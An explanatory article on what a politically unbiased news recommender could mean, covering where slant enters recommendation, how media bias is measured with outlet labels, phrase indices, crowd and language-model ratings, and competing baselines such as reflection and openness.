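# Politically Unbiased News Recommendation: Media Bias, User Preference and Exposure to Diverse Viewpoints

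## What does a news recommender do, and where can political bias enter?

A news recommender selects and orders news articles for readers. The selection can be made by software, editors or both. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) group the organisations that run recommenders by where their news comes from. Online newspapers use them to fill part of the front page or to suggest further stories under an article. Aggregators such as Google News and Apple News select only from other publishers' articles. Social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube mix news with other content in a personalised feed. All of them have to be selective because outlets publish far more in a day than one person can read.

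A politically unbiased news recommender would choose articles for readers without favouring a political side. But the articles usually have a slant already, and many readers prefer one slant to the other. Under some theories of democracy, readers should also see views they would rather skip. People who call for an "unbiased" recommender can therefore want different things.

### One story, from newsroom to phone

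Suppose Norway's parliament votes to raise the tax on large fortunes, and journalists at Aftenposten, the country's leading national newspaper, write an article about it. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the newspaper's mobile front page during a test in the winter of 2023–24, in enough detail to trace what would happen to the article.

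Editors act first. They place the top four articles by hand, and three or four more further down. They also decide which articles the software may choose from when it fills most of the remaining slots. If the tax vote leads the page, no algorithm has put it there. Otherwise it goes into the pool and gets three scores from 0 to 100. Popularity counts recent clicks. Recency combines the time of publication with a "news value" that journalists enter when they publish. Performance reflects how often readers who saw the article on the front page clicked on it. The paper's existing ranking gave these weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and every reader got the same order. The test added a fourth score, for the individual reader:

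score = 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × performance + 0.2 × personal relevance

Suppose the article on the tax vote scores 80, 60 and 70 on the first three. Under the old ranking, its overall score is 72.5 for every reader. Under the new one, it is 76 for a reader whose personal relevance score is 90, and 60 for a reader whose personal relevance score is 10. The second reader may have to scroll much further to find the article. An article's overall score can differ by at most 20 points between readers, because personal relevance has a weight of only 0.2.

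The personal score comes from matrix factorisation, which generally starts from a table with a row for each reader, a column for each article and a mark for each click. The technique gives every reader and every article a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a reader's list by an article's list roughly reproduces the marks. For a pair with no click yet, the product is the prediction. Aftenposten retrained its model every three hours on subscribers' clicks from the previous 21 days. The table doesn't record party or slant, but readers who click the same articles end up with similar numbers, and if those articles lean one way politically, the predictions can lean that way too without anyone intending it.

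Other recommenders work from the text. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research newsletter that has sent subscribers a personal selection of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Its model turns each headline into a list of numbers, combines the lists for the headlines a subscriber has clicked, and scores a new article by how well its list matches the combined one. It uses only headlines, although the Associated Press also supplies topics and the names of people and places. For the tax vote, the model would therefore use only the few words written by a headline editor.

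In the standard cycle described by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *Personalized News Recommendation*, the platform retrieves a small set of candidates from a large pool, ranks them by the reader's inferred interests, shows the top few, records what the reader does and updates the reader's profile for the next round. They warn that clicks are a noisy signal and may not indicate interest at all, but platforms rely on them because news readers rarely leave ratings.

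### Where slant enters

Political bias can enter through the supply of articles, through the ranking and through the reader's own choices. For example, an aggregator might have 100 articles about the tax vote, 60 leaning left and 40 leaning right. If each left-leaning article scores −1 and each right-leaning one +1, the pool averages −0.2. (Assigning such scores to real articles is itself a hard problem.) This average is the supply bias, which exists before the recommender does anything. If the recommender then shows a reader ten of these articles, eight from the left and two from the right, the list averages −0.6, which is the output bias. The difference of −0.4 is the ranking bias, which comes from selecting and ordering the articles. If the reader then opens three of the ten, all left-leaning, that is the reader's own choice, though the list made it easier.

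A recommender can rank news with a political bias even if nobody intended it to. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, argue that recommenders tend to confuse a reader's interest in a topic with a preference for the slant of the articles they have read about it. Someone who cares about tax policy and happens to have read about it in left-leaning outlets leaves the same clicks as someone who wants left-leaning news. They also point to earlier evidence that recommenders can favour one stance on a topic, often the one that most users already held. Ranking by popularity would be enough to cause this on a site where most readers share a political leaning.

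The three sources of bias soon mix. The next version of the model learns from the clicks readers made on a list split eight to two, and readers could not click on articles that the list left out.

### How an article comes to lean

Most of the supply bias comes from ordinary newsroom decisions. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) takes its three basic types of bias from Dave D'Alessio and Mike Allen's 2000 review of 59 quantitative studies of partisan bias in coverage of presidential elections. The types are gatekeeping bias (which stories get in), coverage bias (how much space or airtime each side gets) and statement bias (journalists' own opinions in the reporting). *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviews a much larger literature and divides these types further.

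The tax vote can illustrate most of the forms. An outlet shows gatekeeping bias, which many authors call selection bias, if it leads with a scandal in the governing party and never mentions the vote. It shows coverage bias if it gives the bill's sponsor twelve paragraphs and the main opponent one sentence. Word choice can also introduce bias. Spinde and colleagues give the example of "estate tax" and "death tax", two names for the same tax with very different connotations. Statement bias comes from the reporter's own judgments. One reporter may call a protest that blocks a street "peaceful" and "productive", while another calls it "aggressive" and "disruptive".

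Framing is broader than word choice because it concerns what the story is about. One article may treat the vote as a question of fairness between rich and poor, and another as a question of whether investors will leave the country, and both may be accurate. Omission is harder to spot because a reader would need a second article to notice what the first left out. For example, one report might give the revenue that the tax will raise but not how few people will pay it, while another might do the reverse.

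These forms of bias can occur without any intention to mislead, and *Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) notes that they look the same whatever the motive. A reader's complaint is not good evidence of slant either. Spinde and colleagues describe a well-known study in which pro-Arab and pro-Israeli viewers watched the same American television coverage of the Israeli move into West Beirut, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other side. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) includes a further category, the long-run lean and reputation of a news source, which belongs to the outlet more than the article.

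A recommender repeats some of these decisions when it chooses which events to show from the outlets' articles and how much space to give them. It can correct an outlet's lopsided coverage by showing another outlet's account beside it, but it cannot recover a story that no outlet in the pool reported or a fact that all of them left out.

### What engineers mean by "debiasing"

In the technical literature on recommenders, "bias" usually has nothing to do with politics. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 180 papers in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* and complained that researchers use the word vaguely and inconsistently. They define bias in data as a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the ideal test data. Clicks are biased in this sense because readers can click only on what they were shown, and mostly click on what was near the top.

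Position bias is the simplest example. Suppose 1,000 people open a page. All of them look at the top article and 90 click on it. Only 100 scroll down to the twentieth article, and 20 of those click on it. The raw click rates are 9 per cent and 2 per cent, so a model trained on them without correction will treat the top article as far more attractive. Inverse propensity scoring, a standard correction, divides each rate by the probability that a reader saw the article. The first rate stays at 9 per cent (9 ÷ 1) and the second rises to 20 per cent (2 ÷ 0.1), the click rate among people who reached the twentieth article.

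Chen and colleagues give the general version for estimating a model's average error over all pairs of readers and articles, when only some pairs are on record:

estimated error = (1 / number of all pairs) × sum over recorded pairs of (error ÷ p)

Here p is the probability that a given pair is recorded. A pair enters the sum with probability p and is weighted by 1/p, so on average it counts once, as it would if the record were complete. Statisticians call this estimate unbiased because it equals the true value on average. The method needs p to be above zero for every pair, because if the system never shows an article to a certain kind of reader, the record contains no such pairs to reweight.

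Popularity bias is another common target. Chen and colleagues define it as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity would warrant. Azevedo, Suzumura and Yasui (2024), in *Popular News Always Compete for the User's Attention! POPK*, address it during training. A model normally learns by comparing an article the reader clicked with a few that the reader passed over. Their method replaces some of the passed-over articles with the most popular ones at the time, on the theory that popular stories compete for attention even when they are missing from the list. The "title debiasing" of Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Click the Bait*, corrects for clickbait headlines instead.

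Correcting these biases does not ensure political balance. Even if the model estimated without error how likely each reader is to click on each article once seen, the corrected list for a reader who prefers left-leaning news could lean further left than the old one. The system would then be more politically slanted, despite being less biased in the engineer's sense. The term "selection bias" also has different meanings in the two fields. In media research it means editors choosing which events to cover, while in Chen and colleagues it means users choosing which items to rate.

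"Diversity" causes a similar confusion because it can refer to topics or viewpoints. Azevedo and colleagues worry that popular articles narrow the range of viewpoints, but they measure diversity as the spread across news categories. The Aftenposten test also measured diversity across sections of the paper, and none of its seven indicators concerned political viewpoint. A list that mixes sport, culture and politics can score well on such measures even if all its political articles come from one side.

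### The reader's part

Psychologists had described selective exposure, people's tendency to choose news that agrees with their views, decades before anyone built a news recommender. The web gave readers' tastes more influence over the contents of the newspaper itself. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" in *Being Digital* (1995) for a virtual newspaper tailored to one person. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took up the idea in *Republic.com* (2001) and warned that if citizens each compose their own news, they lose the common stories and chance encounters with other opinions on which public debate depends.

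Negroponte's reader chooses what goes in the paper, but in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) the activist Eli Pariser described readers for whom software makes the choice, often without their knowledge. In one of his examples, a Google search for "BP" gave one person investment news and another person news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Wu and colleagues describe a technical mechanism for this, in which a model that ranks articles only by relevance to a reader's interests may keep recommending articles like those the reader has already clicked. How often filter bubbles form in practice is disputed.

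One of these ideas places responsibility on the reader and the other on personalisation. To distinguish them, researchers need to know what the reader was shown as well as what they clicked. Three clicks on left-leaning articles might come from a list of ten left-leaning articles or from an evenly split list. Aftenposten logged every article that appeared on a subscriber's screen. Many of the earlier tests that Holzleitner and colleagues review did not.

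### Aims that collide

The aggregator in the earlier example has 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning articles, and nine of the reader's last ten political clicks went to the left. The recommender has ten slots to fill. If the aim is to reflect the supply, it shows six articles from the left and four from the right, adding no slant of its own. If the aim is to respect the reader's preference, it shows nine and one, which avoids imposing anyone else's politics on the reader. If the aim is exposure to diverse viewpoints, it might show five and five, or include a position that neither side holds. Someone could sincerely call any of these lists unbiased. They match only when the pool and the reader's clicks are both evenly split, which must be uncommon.

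Bernstein and colleagues see a tension between society's interest in informed citizens and the individual's interest in deciding alone what to read. Higley and colleagues let POPROX subscribers set their own topic preferences, but concede that giving readers more control may mean they get less of the informative news an editor would want them to have. The worry at Aftenposten was that giving the personal score more weight would hide important news from readers who usually read about other things. A team from newsroom, data and product set the 20 per cent weight by judgement rather than by a formula.

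## How is political slant measured?

The aggregator's 100 articles came with scores of −1 and +1, but real articles have no scores, so researchers have to produce them. They ask people to judge an outlet, look at who reads or shares it, count the phrases it uses, or have people or language models judge articles one at a time. These methods put outlets in mostly the same order from left to right, but they differ more on how far apart the outlets are. An outlet's score may also be a poor guide to the slant of a single article.

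### Rating whole outlets

Recommender researchers most often use labels from AllSides, an American company. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, John Gable and Scott McDonald founded it in 2012 because they worried about what technology was doing to the media. AllSides rates outlets as Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right, and researchers usually convert these ratings into scores from −2 to +2.

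In an editorial review, as AllSides describes it, a panel of six to nine people examines an outlet's homepage, politics section and recent articles. The panel has equal numbers of members from the left, centre and right, based on how they rate themselves. Members assess the outlet alone, discuss it as a panel, and then each rate it from −6 to +6. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then averages the three results. A score between −0.99 and +0.99 counts as Center, −3 or below as Left, and +3 or above as Right. The panel can override the average if everyone present agrees on another number. AllSides doesn't use a scoring rubric because it considers fixed weights misleading. For example, a sensational headline above a neutral photo would average out as moderate, though most readers would notice only the headline.

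AllSides also surveys members of the public, who rate headlines and stories without knowing which outlet published them. *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) describes one such survey, in which 438 people took part. On a scale from −9 to +9, MS NOW scored −5.08 and The Daily Wire +3.5. The Hill scored −1.15, just inside Lean Left. Respondents on the right rated it Lean Left, while those on the left and in the centre rated it Center, so a slightly different mix of respondents could have changed its label.

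An outlet's label can also change sharply. AllSides (2026) describes a newer procedure in which six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven full articles. Its first use moved The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump, from Lean Right (+1) to Left (−2) on the five-point scale. Every Bulwark article would switch from right to left in a dataset that replaced the old label with the new one.

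### Scores from the audience

Another approach measures an article's slant by who shares it rather than by its content. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) took the 9 per cent of American Facebook users who stated a political affiliation on their profiles and placed them on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). Each article's score was the average position of those who shared it. For example, an article shared by three liberals (−1 each), a moderate (0) and a conservative (+1) would score −0.4. The researchers scored more than 226,000 hard-news articles this way. The average score was +0.80 for Fox News articles and −0.65 for Huffington Post articles.

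The method is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to read the articles. But Bakshy and colleagues warn that the score describes the people who share an article, not the article's slant. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, explain why the two can differ. Suppose two outlets report almost identically, but one is slightly to the left of the other. If every reader picks the outlet closer to their own views, all the liberals will read one and all the conservatives the other, so the audience scores will be far apart even though the articles are not. Audience scores can therefore rank outlets by slant but can't measure how large the differences are.

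Scoring articles by who shares them also causes a problem when auditing a recommender, because people can share only what they have come across. If the recommender shows a neutral article mostly to conservatives, the article will get a conservative score, which then includes some of the ranking bias the audit is meant to detect.

### Scores from wording

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured a newspaper's slant by whether its language was closer to that of a Republican or a Democrat in Congress. In 2005, for example, congressional Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

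To find such phrases automatically, they took the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record and dropped those that were too rare or too common in newspapers. They then ranked the rest by a chi-squared statistic:

χ² = (R × D′ − D × R′)² ÷ [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the same counts for all other phrases of that length. The statistic is large when the parties differ widely on a phrase that they use often. A simple ratio would have picked out phrases that one Republican happened to say once. They kept the 500 phrases of each length with the highest values.

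Next they estimated, for each phrase, how its share of a politician's speech changed with the politician's ideology, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the district or state. This gave an intercept a and a slope b for every phrase. A newspaper's slant is then

slant = sum of b × (f − a) ÷ sum of b²

where f is the phrase's share of the newspaper's total. Suppose there were only two phrases, and a politician's share of "death tax" was 0.1 + 0.8 × the Bush vote, with "estate tax" making up the rest (0.9 − 0.8 × the Bush vote). A newspaper that used "death tax" 42 per cent of the time would score (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.32) ÷ (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.4. It would sound like a politician from a place where Bush won 40 per cent.

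The index covered 433 daily newspapers, but it was noisy. When applied to politicians, it had a correlation of only 0.61 with their ideology. Squaring this implies that 37 per cent of the variation in the index was signal, and Gentzkow and Shapiro use the other 63 per cent as a benchmark for the noise in the newspapers' scores. They left out one further paper, the Chicago Defender, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. It often used the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress but is ordinary description in a paper with a mainly Black readership.

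### Readers, owners and the slant of the supply

Gentzkow and Shapiro used the index to study why newspapers differ in slant. Within the same market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in more Republican zip codes, so readers seemed to prefer like-minded news. From the sales figures, the researchers estimated that a slant of 0.460 would earn the average paper the most money. The actual average was 0.473. They also estimated that moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost a paper about 18 per cent of its variable profit, though with a wide margin of error.

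They then found that, within states, readers' politics explained 22 per cent of the variation in measured slant, while owners' ideology explained 4 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner resembled one another (a correlation of 0.29), but mostly because owners buy papers in similar places. The correlation fell to 0.09 once the researchers allowed for the state and the local vote. To check that newspapers had not made their readers conservative or liberal, they predicted local politics from church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which a paper's slant is unlikely to have affected, and found that the result hardly changed.

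Readers' politics accounts for 22 per cent of the variation in slant, which is perhaps half of what is left if 63 per cent of the variation is noise. The comparison with owners is the more secure finding, at least for ordinary coverage in American local papers. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that owners may still matter where their own interests are at stake, citing evidence that papers whose parent companies stood to gain from the 1996 Telecommunications Act covered it more favourably. They also doubt that the result applies to countries with different institutions, and mention Silvio Berlusconi's influence on the Italian media.

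If newspapers lean the way their buyers do, the pool of articles available to a news recommender already reflects those buyers' preferences. A recommender that mirrors the pool adds no slant of its own, but it passes on the tastes of those buyers, who may not resemble its own users.

### Judging articles one at a time

Most articles don't contain phrases like "death tax", so Budak and colleagues had people rate articles instead. From 803,146 articles published in 2013 by 15 American outlets, they used software to pick out the 14 per cent about politics, then had 749 online workers read a sample of 10,502. The workers said whether each article was positive or negative towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. An article's score was the average of the two ratings, on a scale from −1 to +1, so one that was somewhat negative about Democrats (+0.5) and neutral about Republicans (0)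 scored +0.25.

The outlets fell in the familiar order from left to right, but their scores were close together. The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News +0.11. About 70 per cent of the descriptive news in the Times was neutral, 20 per cent leaned left and 10 per cent leaned right. At Fox News, opinion pieces averaged +0.28 and news reports +0.03. The two outlets gave similar space to most topics, apart from scandals. Democratic scandals made up 4 per cent of political articles in the Times and almost 10 per cent at Fox.

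Language models now make it possible to score every article. For *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o explain each article's leaning and then rate it from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). Their 2024 data covers more than 150,000 articles from ten publishers. Three doctoral students in communication checked 50 of the articles. They agreed with the model's analysis of the leaning in 73 per cent of cases, agreed somewhat in another 13 per cent, and disagreed to some degree in 11 per cent. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the students saw the model's answer before giving their own. Haider and colleagues acknowledge this anchoring problem, but say they wanted to know whether a user would find the labels reasonable.

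Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, compared a language model's slant ratings with those of experts. Two experts rated articles from −3 to +3 without seeing the outlet, and a third person stepped in when they disagreed about the direction. The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 3,033 of these articles and tested it on 726 others. Training raised the rank correlation with the experts from 0.50 to 0.71. The ordinary correlation was 0.76, against an estimated maximum of 0.91, given the experts' own inconsistency. The model's score was within half a point of the experts' label for 83 per cent of articles, and closer to each expert than the experts were to each other.

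That is about as good as one could expect from a classifier trained on human opinion, but it is still agreement with particular people. Both experts described themselves as weakly liberal. This is less worrying because the model's scores also have a correlation of 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, a ratings company that has one person from the left, one from the centre and one from the right rate each article.

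The measured distance between outlets also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Braghieri and colleagues put the Times and Fox 0.88 points apart on a scale five points wide, or 18 per cent of its width. In the crowd ratings, the gap is 0.16 points, or 8 per cent of the scale's width. The years and samples differ, but so do the instructions. The crowd workers judged only how an article treated the two parties, while the experts also considered policy positions and choice of issues. If an article argued for a wealth tax without mentioning a party, the workers could rate it neutral while the experts placed it well to the left.

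### Does an article share its outlet's slant?

Many recommender studies do not score articles individually. Earl and colleagues use a common research dataset that gives every article the AllSides score of its outlet. *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (Shivaram, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full collection as 900,000 articles from only 41 sources.

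In *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (2020), Soumen Ganguly, Juhi Kulshrestha, Jisun An and Haewoon Kwak examined three assumptions behind this practice: that labellers' own politics don't affect their labels, that articles follow their outlet's leaning, and that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics. They found that all three could fail even in a small dataset of hand-labelled articles.

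The other evidence on whether labellers' politics affect their ratings is mixed. The crowd workers' ratings did not correlate with their party, but the AllSides respondents did split over The Hill. Perhaps people agree more easily on how one article treats a party than on a source's overall bias.

An outlet's average slant is a poor guide to the slant of its individual articles. Braghieri and colleagues found that, after correcting for disagreement between raters, 70 per cent of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. At both the Times and Fox, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's average. Much of the spread comes from opinion pieces, 43 per cent of which scored at least 2 in either direction, compared with 2 per cent of other articles.

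Giving every article its outlet's average slant can hide political differences in what people read, because readers and software can select articles within an outlet. Braghieri and colleagues measured polarisation on Facebook in 2019 as the average slant of the articles Republicans clicked minus the average for Democrats, divided by five. The result was 0.16 when they scored each article separately and 0.10 when they used outlet averages. Among people who went straight to an outlet's homepage, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in the slant of the articles they read within that outlet. Outlet averages therefore seem to lose the most information when articles reach readers one by one through a feed, which is also how many recommenders deliver them.

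An audit that relies on outlet labels could miss bias in the ranking. In an extreme case, a recommender draws on a single outlet labelled −1, half of whose articles are really at −2 and half at 0. The recommender sends one reader only the −2 articles and another only the neutral ones. Both lists average −1 by outlet label, the same as the pool, so the measured ranking bias is zero. If each article is scored separately, the ranking bias is −1 for the first reader and +1 for the second.

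Outlet labels are still useful for ranking outlets. When Braghieri and colleagues averaged their article scores by outlet, the averages correlated at 0.87 with the Facebook sharing scores. But audits that count AllSides labels can establish only which sources a list draws on.

### Topics, omissions and other countries

A single score per outlet also hides differences between topics. Fox was to the right of the Times on every issue that Budak and colleagues examined, but both outlets' coverage of Democratic scandals leaned right. An outlet label would count a Times report on such a scandal as left-leaning. A single score can misrepresent a reader in the same way. Shivaram and colleagues cite Pew Research Center polling in which many Americans held liberal views on one topic and conservative views on another.

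Scoring omission requires comparing articles. Haider and colleagues use software that groups each day's articles by event, collects the factual sentences, and merges those that are nearly identical. The results show which publishers reported a given fact and which left it out. Someone still has to judge whether a missing fact mattered and which side its absence helped.

All these scales also use a single left-right line, usually an American one. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) defines its bias categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials. Such a line fits badly when an important dispute doesn't divide the left from the right. In Norway, the Conservatives and many in Labour favour joining the European Union, while the Socialist Left and the rural Centre Party oppose it. Both supporters and opponents of membership could therefore score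 −1 or +1. A recommender for Aftenposten would need a separate scale for that debate.

### From scored articles to a scored list

Once every article has a score from −2 to +2, a researcher can describe a whole list. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, use three measures:

average slant = sum of scores ÷ number of articles

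extremeness = sum of absolute scores ÷ number of articles

normalised entropy = −(sum of p log p) ÷ log 5

Absolute scores drop the minus sign, so −2 and +2 both count as 2. In the entropy formula, p is the share of the list's articles with a given score, and a score with no articles adds zero. Dividing by log 5 makes the maximum 1, which a list reaches when its articles are spread evenly over all five scores.

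If half of a list's articles are at −2 and half are at +2, the average is 0 and the extremeness is 2. The entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) ÷ log 5, which is log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 0.43. The table covers four other lists.

| List | Average slant | Extremeness | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at −2, half at +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.43 |
| A fifth at each score | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
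| Half at +1, half at +2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| A third each at 0, +1 and +2 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

The first three lists all average zero, so they are equally balanced by that measure, but they expose readers to different ranges of views. The first contains nothing from either side, the second contains only the two extremes, and the third covers the full range. An average of zero shows only that any left and right scores cancel out.

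Extremeness separates these three lists but does not measure direction. Liu and colleagues point out that a list with an extremeness of 1 might contain both −1 and +1 articles or only −1 articles. Entropy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The list split between +1 and +2 has the same entropy as the one split between −2 and +2, and the list with nothing left of centre has higher entropy than both.

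The measures can also give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues let some users of a test recommender adjust its political settings. By the end of the session, those users' recommendations were less extreme on average (down 0.20) but also less diverse (entropy down 0.17). This was an improvement if the aim was moderation, but not if it was variety.

None of the three measures accounts for what the articles argue, which is one reason other researchers have built diversity measures from democratic theory. With outlet labels, even identical articles can count as diverse. If five outlets, one from each AllSides category, publish the same Associated Press report, a list of the five copies has an average slant of 0 and an entropy of 1, the highest possible.

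## Unbiased compared with what?

Whether a list of articles looks biased depends on the baseline, which is the distribution of viewpoints that someone treats as the proper comparison. A list with an average slant of −0.5 looks biased if the baseline averages zero, but it looks like a fair sample if the baseline is the articles available that day and they also averaged −0.5. People who argue about biased recommenders often don't state their baseline, as in the dispute over Apple News.

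A recommender could be called unbiased by at least six standards. It could match the mix of articles available, give each side equal space, match the population's views, match the reader's taste, select on quality alone, or choose the list that all sides would approve of equally. Each standard has a serious argument for it, and they produce different lists for most pools of articles.

### What the ranking adds

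To separate the slant of a ranking from the slant of its material, a researcher needs data on both. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, had such data for Twitter's search engine. They averaged the scores of all tweets containing a query to get the supply bias (their term is "input bias"), measured the output bias of the results that users saw, and took the difference as the ranking bias, so that

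output bias = supply bias + ranking bias

Their output bias takes account of order, because people look mostly at the top of a list. They compute the average score of the first result, the first two, the first three, and so on, then average those averages. In a list of ten, the top story counts in all ten averages, including the early ones that cover only a few stories. The last story counts only in the average of all ten, so the top story has about 29 times its weight.

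The order of the stories can change the measured bias a good deal. Suppose a list has six stories at −1, three at 0 and one at +1. Its simple average is −0.5 in any order. With the six at the top and the +1 story at the bottom, the weighted output bias is −0.88. In the reverse order, it is +0.03. An audit that only counts articles would give both orders the same score.

Kulshrestha and colleagues collected the top 20 Twitter search results for 25 political queries every ten minutes during a week in December 2015 when both American parties held a primary debate. They also collected more than 8.2 million tweets that the search could draw from. They scored each tweet by its author's likely politics, with positive scores for Democratic and negative scores for Republican. Tweets about the 14 Republican candidates averaged +0.07, but the search results averaged −0.11, so the ranking shifted the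 average by −0.18. For the three Democratic candidates, the ranking moved the average from +0.38 to +0.52. On average, Twitter's ranking shifted results towards the candidate's own party. Sorting the tweets by retweets alone gave similar figures for most queries, which suggests that much of the shift came from popularity and did not require a political rule.

Even this method depends on what counts as the supply. A random sample of all tweets averaged +0.30, so if all of Twitter is the supply, searching for a Republican candidate's name shifted the average by −0.23 before any ranking took place. A news aggregator's supply could be everything published that day, everything from the publishers it has contracts with, or only the articles its editors have cleared. If an aggregator excludes an outlet from the start, its ranking will show no bias against that outlet.

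The formula also means that a recommender can add no slant and still show an unslanted list only if the supply already averages zero. If the supply bias is −0.5, for example, a ranking that adds nothing leaves the output bias at −0.5, and the ranking must add +0.5 to bring it to zero. Earl and colleagues avoided this conflict in their tests by using 40,000 articles with equal numbers at each of the five slant scores. A real newsroom or aggregator has to work with whatever journalists have written, which may not be balanced.

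### One pool, five lists

Suppose journalists have written 100 stories about a proposed law. Sixty favour side A (−1), 30 favour neither side (0) and 10 favour side B (+1), so the supply bias is −0.5. The recommender has ten places to fill. In polls, 30 per cent of the population is on side A, 40 per cent in the centre and 30 per cent on side B. The reader mostly clicks on stories that favour B. An accuracy check would pass 90 per cent of the stories for A, 90 per cent of those in the centre and 50 per cent of those for B.

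The table shows the list each baseline would produce, using simple averages. The last column gives the number of stories in that list that would fail the accuracy check if the recommender picked at random within each group.

| Baseline | A / centre / B | Output bias | Ranking bias | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 6 / 3 / 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Equal space | 4 / 2 / 4 | 0 | +0.5 | 2.6 |
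| Population | 3 / 4 / 3 | 0 | +0.5 | 2.2 |
| Reader's taste | 1 / 1 / 8 | +0.7 | +1.2 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 6.3 / 3.1 / 0.6 | −0.57 | −0.07 | 0 |

The accuracy row has fractions because it averages over many lists. Equal approval has no row because it depends on what people on each side think of a list, which nobody can work out from slant scores.

The best argument for matching the supply is that the recommender's operators don't have to decide which opinions deserve more room. Publishers have already decided that, so the operators are responsible only for any change the recommender makes to the balance, and they can show by counting articles that it made none.

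The main objection is that there is no particular reason to treat the supply of articles as the right standard. It partly reflects what newspaper buyers like, as Gentzkow and Shapiro found, and the number of articles is easy to change. If an outlet on side B published 50 lightly rewritten copies of one story, the pool would become 60/30/60 and its average would rise to zero. The matching list would then be 4/2/4, even though neither the law nor the public's view of it had changed.

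### Reflection and openness

Media scholars debated a similar choice long before news recommenders existed. In 1983 Denis McQuail and Jan van Cuilenburg proposed two norms for judging media diversity, reflection and openness, as *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble* (2014) recounts. Reflection means that media content mirrors society's differences in politics, religion, culture and social conditions, roughly in proportion. Openness means that the media give "perfectly equal access to their channels" to all people and all ideas.

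The two norms give the same result when opinion is evenly spread, so the equal-space and population rows of the table have the same averages. If the population instead split 50/30/20, reflection would give a list of 5/3/2, with an output bias of −0.3, while openness would still give A and B the same number of places.

Supporters of reflection can point out that it ties a view's share of the news to the number of people who hold it, much as proportional representation does for seats in a parliament. It also gives readers an accurate picture of how common each view is, whereas someone who sees a 4/2/4 list every day may come to think that a view held by one person in five is as common as its rival.

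In *On competition, access and diversity in media, old and new* (1999), Van Cuilenburg objected to the reflective standard because "social change usually begins with minority views and movements". If a view gets space only in proportion to its present support, it has little chance to win more, and the majority seldom has to defend itself. *Responsive diversity* (2020) goes further and calls the standard obsolete. It proposes that journalists represent all opinions equally, while responding to citizens' concerns by putting the information into perspective.

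Reflection is also hard to put into practice, because it requires a survey on every disputed issue and a decision about whom to survey. A national newspaper could reflect the country, its subscribers or the readers in one region. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, take a shortcut in their proposed measure of how well a list represents opinions:

representation = sum over opinions of p × log(p ÷ q)

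Here q is an opinion's share of the list and p is its target share. The score is zero when they match and rises as they diverge. An outlet can choose a target that mirrors society, treats all opinions equally or favours the less common ones, depending on its theory of democracy. But Vrijenhoek and colleagues take p from the pool of articles for the target that is meant to mirror society. In the example, the 3/4/3 list matches the population but scores 0.22 (with natural logarithms), while the 6/3/1 list matches the pool and scores zero. When the supply is slanted, a list can therefore get the best score by matching what publishers produce, even though the score is described as measuring a match with the public.

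The case for openness is that readers cannot weigh arguments they never see, and that neither an argument's popularity nor the budget of the outlets behind it shows whether it is any good. American broadcasters once had to follow a mild version of this norm, the Fairness Doctrine, which took effect in 1949 and required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* attributes the rule partly to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which meant the market could not ensure that people heard every relevant argument. Many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding controversial topics, and a recommender could similarly leave out politics.

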